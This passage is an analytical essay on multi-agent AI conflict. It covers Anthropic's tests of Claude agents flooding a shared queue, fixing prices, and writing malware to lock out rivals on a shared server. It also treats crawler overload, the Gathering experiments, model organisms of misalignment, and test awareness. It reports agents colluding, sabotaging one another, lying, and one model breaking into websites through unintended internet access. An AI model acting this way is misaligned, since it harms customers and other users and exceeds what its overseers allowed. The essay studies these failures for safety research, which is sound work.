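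Anthropic saw severe crowding when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled if the agents had taken turns, so it's unclear how much work was lost to the congestion.

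Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. An agent that asks more often gets more chances at a slot, so a mixed group of agents might flood the queue too. Copies make this worse because they are likely to find the same tactic at about the same time, and none of them is likely to hold back. Anthropic could separate the effect of similarity from the incentive to ask often by comparing groups of copies with groups of different models.

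In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their total reward. The argument for cooperation between copies assumes that copies will choose alike. These near-copies did, but they chose to defect, so similarity alone does not ensure cooperation.

In another of Anthropic's tests, agents made matching choices, which led to collusion. Three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, a model of competition in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this game undercut each other until their prices are close to the wholesale price.

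Suppose three sellers buy at 10 and sell at 15, and 30 customers divide evenly among them. Each seller makes 10 × 5 = 50 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all 30 customers and makes 120. If the others match the new price in the next round, everyone makes 40 from then on. The cut earns the first seller an extra 70 once but costs it 10 in each later round, so it is worse off after more than seven later rounds. A seller that expects its rivals to match therefore has good reason not to cut, and it can easily predict a rival that is a copy of the same model.

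When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts both as collusion, but matching prices alone are weak evidence, because competition would also bring all the sellers to one price. The gap between the matched price and 10 would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

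Similarity between agents can lead to crowding or collusion, depending on what the situation rewards. In the queue, the agents would have done better by acting differently from one another, for example by taking turns. In the market, they did better by all keeping prices high, so customers paid more. Hammond and colleagues would class the market case as collusion, like the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

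To reduce crowding, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the model's tendency to collaborate. Its other tests had mixed results. In one, 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, and learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. In another, agents that could communicate each had to build something impressive, and more than half still chose one of two kinds of program. Agents that can communicate to take turns in a queue can also communicate to fix prices when they are sellers, a difficulty that Anthropic doesn't discuss.

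Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. This variety should reduce crowding, but perhaps only slightly if thousands of firms use the same few models with similar instructions.

### Crawlers and code-hosting sites

In 2025, the operators of several code-hosting sites, including SourceHut and the GNOME desktop project's site, complained that crawlers, which are programs that download web pages automatically, were overloading their servers. Many of these crawlers were collecting data for AI companies.

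Such sites are especially vulnerable because they generate many pages only when a visitor asks for them. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 recorded changes can offer up to 10 million pages, one for each file as it stood after each change. People rarely open most of these, but a crawler that follows every link will request them all. Each company wants its own copy of the data, and the site pays for the traffic.

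This is a common-pool resource problem in which crawlers share the capacity of someone else's server. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Anthropic says that its crawler follows these instructions. But crawlers can ignore the file, and a company whose crawler does so can collect more data than one that complies. GNOME and others therefore began requiring each visitor's browser to solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page. The puzzle takes little computation for a single reader, but the work adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages.

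The overload shows that AI companies competing for data can exhaust a shared resource without any of their programs attacking another. A crawler can add to the load without detecting the others. Most crawlers follow rules that programmers wrote, so the overload doesn't show how learned agents behave.

### How much a developer's own tests can establish

In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents coordinated without permission. Anderson describes this as collusion in settings where each agent should have worked independently. But Anthropic says that its own cybersecurity incidents each involved a single copy of Claude.

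There are few public cases of agents fighting each other, and the most detailed come from one developer, Anthropic, which built the models, designed the tests and chose which excerpts to publish. These cases may still be enough to show that such conflicts occur. Anthropic has little commercial reason to invent reports of its own products writing malware, and the accidental case arose without a test designed to provoke conflict.

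The migration test was deliberately set up to cause conflict among the three agents, as TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* notes. Loukides objected that Gathering's designers had supplied the weapon. That objection is weaker here, because the Claude agents had a general-purpose computer and had to devise their own attacks. They could also have stopped and asked for help, as some eventually did. The headline's word "paranoid" is misleading, because the agents really were undoing each other's work.

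The evidence that newer models make peace more often is weaker. With 120 episodes, chance could change the 98% figure by only a few percentage points, but the models differ in age, size and training, and Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of any of these. All were Claude models facing the same kind of dispute. Mythos 5 may also have suspected it was being tested. Anthropic found that it considers this possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models, although reducing its awareness of being tested did not dramatically change its behaviour in other evaluations.

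Anderson argues that the trend could reverse as training by reward becomes more intense. Agents may pursue their tasks so hard that small mistakes in a set-up lead to conflict, even where everyone is supposed to cooperate. The maths agents fit this description, but neither their case nor the migration test shows that training was the cause. Testing his claim would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in how much of this training they had.

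The published figures are not enough to forecast how often agents that share a workspace will come into conflict. Anthropic's monitoring found one turf war, and the system card reports such conflicts in well under one in 10,000 of the monitored model responses. But most of those responses probably came from agents that had a workspace to themselves. Anthropic gives no separate rate for agents that share one, which is the rate a company planning to run several agents on one server would want to know.

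The count may also be too low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on another of the company's documents, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would reliably catch serious misbehaviour. He points out that in one evaluation Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

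## What small experiments can show about more capable systems

There are too few public cases of deployed agents fighting each other to forecast from, so predictions about later systems rely on experiments. The argument from Gathering to such systems runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents trained only on their own reward learned to attack more when apples were scarce.
2. They did so because removing a rival left them more apples later.
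3. Future agents will also learn from reward and share limited resources.
4. Nothing else about those agents will block or reverse the effect.
5. Future agents will therefore attack each other more when resources are scarce.

Leibo and colleagues directly observed that agents attacked more when apples were scarce. The explanation that agents attack rivals to get more apples later fits their finding that agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily. Developers already train language models with rewards and run several of them on one server. Extending the result to more capable systems also requires assuming that nothing else will block or reverse the effect, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

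### Which way each difference could bias the result

The agents in Gathering began with no knowledge and had to discover every tactic by acting at random. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about sharing, which may restrain it. If so, it is less dangerous than the Gathering results suggest. But its training text also describes sabotage, so it can try sabotage on its first move, without millions of steps of practice, and in that respect it is more dangerous than the agents in Gathering.

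Agents in Gathering could not offer a truce, so the game probably produces more fighting than a similar one with messages would. But messages also make possible some harms that a game without communication can't reveal. In Trust-and-Split, a small language model learned to lie to its opponent about the rules, and Claude sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices.

One of the eight actions in Gathering was a beam that had no use except against the rival. Agents exploring at random were certain to try it, so attacks were more likely than in a setting where agents would have to invent them. The short list of actions also rules out attacks that the designers didn't think of, such as the disguised programs that Claude agents wrote on a shared server. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*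 that a test with few tools may not reveal that an agent is bad at deciding when and how to use the many tools it will have in deployment.

The agents always earned 1 point per apple and nothing for anything else, whereas a person's instructions have unstated limits. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which implies a size and a budget. An agent that respects such limits would hold back when the apple agents did not, so the fixed reward probably exaggerates conflict. But the fixed reward also leaves out a common source of trouble, because a real agent can take an instruction too literally.

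Each pair of agents in Gathering learned together, with the same kind of network and the same amount of practice. Two evenly matched agents may fight longer than an uneven pair would, so the results may overstate conflict between unequal agents. In games where agents learn to cooperate, training them together is more likely to overstate cooperation, since partners that have adapted to each other may fail to cooperate with strangers.

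One advantage of small networks as evidence is that they can't recognise a test and behave better because of it. In the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic judged that language models were probably not yet very aware of their situation either. That judgement is out of date, since Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 could readily tell simulated tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may hide misconduct or act out the violent story the test suggests, so tests could underestimate or overestimate its misconduct in real use.

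Because these biases go in different directions, no single correction can turn a laboratory rate into a real-world rate. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. If agents attacked in 2% of runs and the factor were 5, an organisation would plan for 10%. This is a reasonable way to plan, but someone has to choose the factor, and multiplying doesn't change a rate of zero, such as GPT-4.1's in the starvation trials. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberate stress tests to find rare failures, because many repetitions under normal conditions may miss them.

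### Whether findings survive a change of scale

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that growth in scale often brings new kinds of behaviour, an idea he takes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. One of his examples is the GPT-3 models, which nobody had trained specifically to translate. When the prompt included a few sample translations, their scores on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 5 to 25 as model size grew from 100 million to 400 million weights.

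Another example is grokking. After 1,000 training steps, networks trained on certain small mathematical datasets got every training example right but failed on almost all new ones. After about 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, and by 1 million steps it was nearly perfect.

Both examples are reasons not to extrapolate from the two network sizes tested in Gathering. Steinhardt also argues that breaks in trends are becoming more common, so anyone who extrapolates from past trends should expect more breaks. His evidence is four cases between about 1995 and 2021, and he concedes that his selection probably favours recent ones.

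Steinhardt still sees value in small experiments because he thinks many findings survive such breaks. Researchers discovered in 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and later kinds of network have had the same weakness. Some of the founders of molecular biology studied viruses that infect bacteria, and much of what they learned also holds for people. One reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about people, whereas someone who had only ever studied bacteria might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two.

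Steinhardt's two arguments are compatible, because a finding from a small system can hold in a larger one if its cause is also present there. In Gathering, training made firing more likely because firing led to reward. Training a language model by reward likewise makes rewarded behavior more likely, and language models trained this way did become greedy in simple games. However, the difficulty of aiming a beam is specific to Gathering. An agent on a shared server can lock out a rival with a single command, so the part of the 2017 result that depends on that difficulty may not apply there.

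### Producing the failure on purpose

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes that researchers deliberately create AI systems with the failures they fear, to study the causes and test remedies. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this to mouse studies, in which scientists reproduce a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

The post ranks such demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, researchers train or prompt a system to misbehave, as Piatti and colleagues did when they added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit. Failures that appear without instruction, but in conditions that favour them, are more realistic, as in Gathering and Anthropic's migration test. Failures under ordinary conditions are stronger evidence, and the unplanned turf war among the Mythos 5 maths agents comes close to this. The strongest evidence would be conflict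 that persists after developers train agents specifically to avoid it, but no public case clearly shows this.

Hubinger and colleagues want to measure how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce. By this measure, conflict between agents isn't far away. A selfish reward was enough to make models from three families greedy, and Claude agents with incompatible orders wrote malware without being prompted to.

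*Model Organisms of Misalignment* acknowledges the risk that a failure created in the laboratory may have a different cause from the real one. Suppose one agent is selfish because its prompt tells it to be, and another because reward training changed its weights. Rewriting the prompt might fix the first agent but not the second. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend producing each failure in many ways and looking for explanations that hold across all of them. A commenter on the post doubts that the early, heavily steered demonstrations are strong evidence about real use, but accepts the later, more realistic ones as reasonable evidence.

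Defection has appeared with several learning methods and in both small networks and language models, which satisfies a version of this test. For small trained agents, evidence that scarcity affects attacks still comes only from the 2017 experiment, so that finding does not yet satisfy it.

### Agents with the same score

Even a well-chosen measure can hide differences that matter. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) define this problem formally in *Position*, a paper on behavioural tests for AI agents. Let M(π) be the score of policy π, and φ(π) a property the researcher cares about, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if two policies have the same M but different φ.

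An agent in Gathering might never fire its beam because it can't aim, while an agent in a similar game might never fire because it expects retaliation. Both would score zero for aggressiveness, but only the first would be likely to start firing if the beam became easier to aim. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to build variants of a test that can tell such agents apart. They also cite work by Voelcker and colleagues in which the best learning algorithm differed between two seemingly equivalent versions of a task.

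Researchers who use language models in place of people have a similar problem. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that simulated groups can reproduce the overall course of cooperation in human groups even when the individual agents do not behave like the people in those groups. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) warns that a model may reproduce a human effect for the wrong reason, and recommends checking each agent's role separately. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), simulations that are merely plausible may fail when conditions change.

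This criticism applies only partly to safety tests. They study a Claude model itself, not as a substitute for a person, but they still use its behaviour in a grid world as a substitute for its behaviour on a company's server. Even if the attack rates in the two settings matched, the causes might differ, and a remedy that worked in one could fail in the other.

### Pricing algorithms in the laboratory and at the pump

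Pricing algorithms offer a rare chance to compare a small experiment with a real market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated sellers repeatedly set prices in a standard economic model of competition. The sellers used Q-learning, the same basic method the apple agents used. They could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

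The sellers kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one seller cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a limited time, and then prices gradually rose again. Suppose, with invented figures, that two sellers buy at 10, sell at 16 and share 20 customers equally, so that each earns 60 per round. A seller that drops its price to 15 gets all the customers and earns 100. If both then sell at 12 for two rounds, each earns only 20 per round. The seller that cut its price gains 40 in the first round but loses 40 in each of the next two, leaving it 40 worse off overall.

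A seller can punish a price cut only if it can respond to earlier prices, but the apple-collecting agents in Gathering had no memory. Calvano and colleagues found the same result when they varied the number of sellers, gave them unequal costs or demand, and added several forms of uncertainty. Nobody has tested the effect of scarcity in Gathering under such a wide range of conditions.

The field evidence comes from the German petrol market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. The 28% rise in margins that Hammond and colleagues cite occurred in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, but not where only one had. Stations with no local competitor showed no such increase.

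Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also have benefited stations without competitors. The field data therefore support the claim that competition weakens when rivals all use such algorithms. They are weaker evidence of how this happens, because vendors keep their methods secret and outsiders can't check whether the software learns or punishes price cuts as the simulated sellers did.

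The simulated sellers' slow learning is another reason for doubt, since they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. A station that changed its price ten times a day would need about 137 years to get through 500,000 rounds. Commercial software must therefore learn faster, practise on simulated or past data, or use a different method.

Claude agents have also matched each other's prices without a private channel, so similar behaviour has appeared in very different kinds of agents. The causes may differ, however, because the Q-learning sellers had to find their strategy by trial and error, while the Claude models had already learned about price wars from their training text.

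Pricing software closely resembles its laboratory model, since both set prices to earn profits while watching rivals do the same. No deployed system resembles Gathering that closely. The pricing precedent is therefore good evidence that results from small learners can carry over to real markets, but weak evidence that Gathering's results will carry over to deployed systems.

### The claims of 2017, one by one

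The table adds to the claims of Leibo and colleagues a forecast that some news reports drew from their work.

| Claim | Strength of claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training alone can produce defection | Existence | Small networks overharvested in several commons games, and three families of language models learned greedy play | Supported |
| Scarcity raises conflict | Directional | A food reserve almost ended proposals to expel members in Rehm's lake, but a higher cost of living slightly lowered the share of attacks in Pasichnyk's arena | Supported in one setting, contradicted in another |
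| Longer horizons raise conflict | Directional | No known later study varied the discount factor and counted attacks | Untested |
| Greater capacity raises or lowers conflict, depending on the game | Directional | Capability had different effects in different later games, but no study changed only how hard it was to attack | Supported in outline, cause untested |
| More capable AI systems will be more aggressive in real use | Forecast | Nobody has measured rates of conflict across comparable deployments | Untested |

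Reward training can produce defection, but it doesn't always. Ríos and colleagues trained agents that harvested with restraint, and Yasir and colleagues trained agents that cooperated to hunt stag. Piche and colleagues compared selfish rewards with summed ones, and their results are good evidence that selfish rewards make defection more likely.

Findings on scarcity disagree partly because Rehm changed the food supply, while Pasichnyk changed how much agents needed to survive. The agents' options also differed, since expelling a member left more fish for the rest, but an attack in the arena brought no food. Scarcity and conflict may not have a simple relationship. Even in the worked example for Gathering, the gain from tagging another agent did not rise steadily as apples became scarcer.

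Patience could also increase or reduce conflict. It favours attack in Gathering, but in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it can favour cooperation, because the other player can retaliate. The result should depend on whether agents can respond to each other's past behaviour. Patience, which the discount factor sets, is also different from the ability to complete long tasks. A language model may be able to work for days without having learned to value distant rewards the way Q-learning agents do.

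### What greater capability does to conflict

Later studies have used several measures of capability. In GovSim, the strongest models preserved the resource most often. OpenAI's early reasoning models, by contrast, contributed less to a shared project than conventional models did. In the harshest version of Rehm's simulation, more reasoning helped groups survive, but only because they expelled members. Masumori and Ikegami's starvation trials showed no consistent difference between large and small models.

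These results conflict less if greater capability mainly makes difficult behaviour possible, as Leibo and colleagues proposed for network size. The effect then depends on which behaviour is difficult. Suppose an agent can ignore a rival, attack it or negotiate with it. Ignoring the rival gains nothing. An attack costs 2 to attempt and brings 6 if it succeeds, and a deal costs 1 to negotiate and brings 5 if it holds. With invented chances of success, three agents would face these choices:

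| Agent | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance that a deal holds | Value of attacking | Value of negotiating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | ignore |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | attack |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.4 | 3.75 | negotiate |

A researcher who compared only the weak and middling agents would conclude that capability increases aggression, while one who compared only the middling and strong agents would conclude that it reduces it. Neither conclusion would hold outside the range tested, and the 2017 comparison of two network sizes has the same limitation. The example also assumes that deals eventually become reliable. If neither side could verify the other's promises, and deals therefore held only half the time, the strong agent would do better to attack.

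Anthropic's migration test fits this account. Even the older Claude models could lock out a rival, which took only a few commands. A truce was harder, because an agent had to work out that its rivals were following conflicting orders, find a way to reach them and persuade them all to agree. Given this difference in difficulty, more capable agents should make peace more often, which matches the higher truce rates of the newer models. But this explanation came after the results, and the models also differ in training.

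Two of Anthropic's other tests examined skills that agents might need to reach an agreement. In one, a model chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a source might be unreliable, but it could detect the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

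In the other test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, and only the facts held by individual agents showed which was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. When a single agent had all the facts, every model chose correctly almost every time.

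The weaker models could therefore solve the problem alone but not together, and a test of a single agent would not have revealed this. Knowing whom to believe should help agents settle a dispute, but it could also help an agent judge which lies others will believe. The agents in these tests were not competing for anything, so the results don't show that models with these skills fight less.

Training can matter more than size, as when a small Qwen model learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, which is about seventeen times larger. Comparisons between model generations therefore reflect changes in training as well as capability. Anthropic concludes from the migration test that a model's skill at tasks and its behaviour towards other agents can vary independently. One developer's tests can't show that this is true in general, but they are a good reason not to expect models to become peaceful just by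 becoming more capable.

The evidence best supports the view that greater capability can lead to more conflict or less, depending on which behaviour agents had lacked the skill for. A more capable agent is better at what its training and situation reward, and behaviour that was previously too difficult can become worthwhile. To predict the effect in a new setting, we would need to know how hard it is to attack there and how hard it is to reach a reliable agreement.

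### A more informative experiment

In Gathering, the researchers controlled the supply of apples, and a new experiment should also control how scarce the resource is. Several language-model agents could share an online service that accepts a limited number of requests per hour, like the one in the maths agents' turf war. Researchers could vary the limit, keep the tasks, tools and prompts the same, and count how often one agent shuts down another's programs. The agents would be free to wait, talk or ask a person for help.

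Changing one condition at a time can miss causes that work only in combination, as scarcity and long removals did in the worked example for Gathering. Researchers could test four groups, with a low or high limit and with or without a message channel. Comparing two groups that differ in one condition still isolates its effect. They should repeat the test with several prompt wordings, because one sentence drastically changed the agents' choices in Rehm's simulations.

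The groups would also have to be much larger than in the starvation trials, which probably had six runs. If attacks occurred in 10% of runs under one condition and 20% under another, researchers would need about 200 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Held-out partners are agents that the tested agent did not meet in training. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on evaluating agents against diverse partners. For the request-limit experiment, held-out partners could include other developers' models, older versions of the same model and an agent that breaks its promises. If a model shared the service peacefully with copies of itself but fought with unfamiliar agents, a test using only copies would give false reassurance.

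Researchers should also record their predictions before running the experiment. The REINS post called the network-size results fairly obvious but got them backwards, and a written prediction would have exposed the mistake. Researchers did collect predictions in a case described in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. Training language models on narrowly harmful data can make them misbehave much more widely, and experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected it. Choosing the measure of conflict in advance would also stop researchers from picking whichever one gave the most striking result.

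Finally, researchers should run the same task on each new generation of models. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends preparing such experiments early so they are ready to rerun, and testing versions saved at different points in a single training run. These versions share a design and a data source, so comparing them removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between generations.

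The models must act in these tests, because questions alone can overestimate what they can do. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could give characters false beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. Each task also had a version in which the model only answered questions about what the characters believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act, while GPT-5 did about equally well in both versions. A published task may also enter later models' training data, so each rerun should include new versions with the same rules and payoffs but different names and stories.
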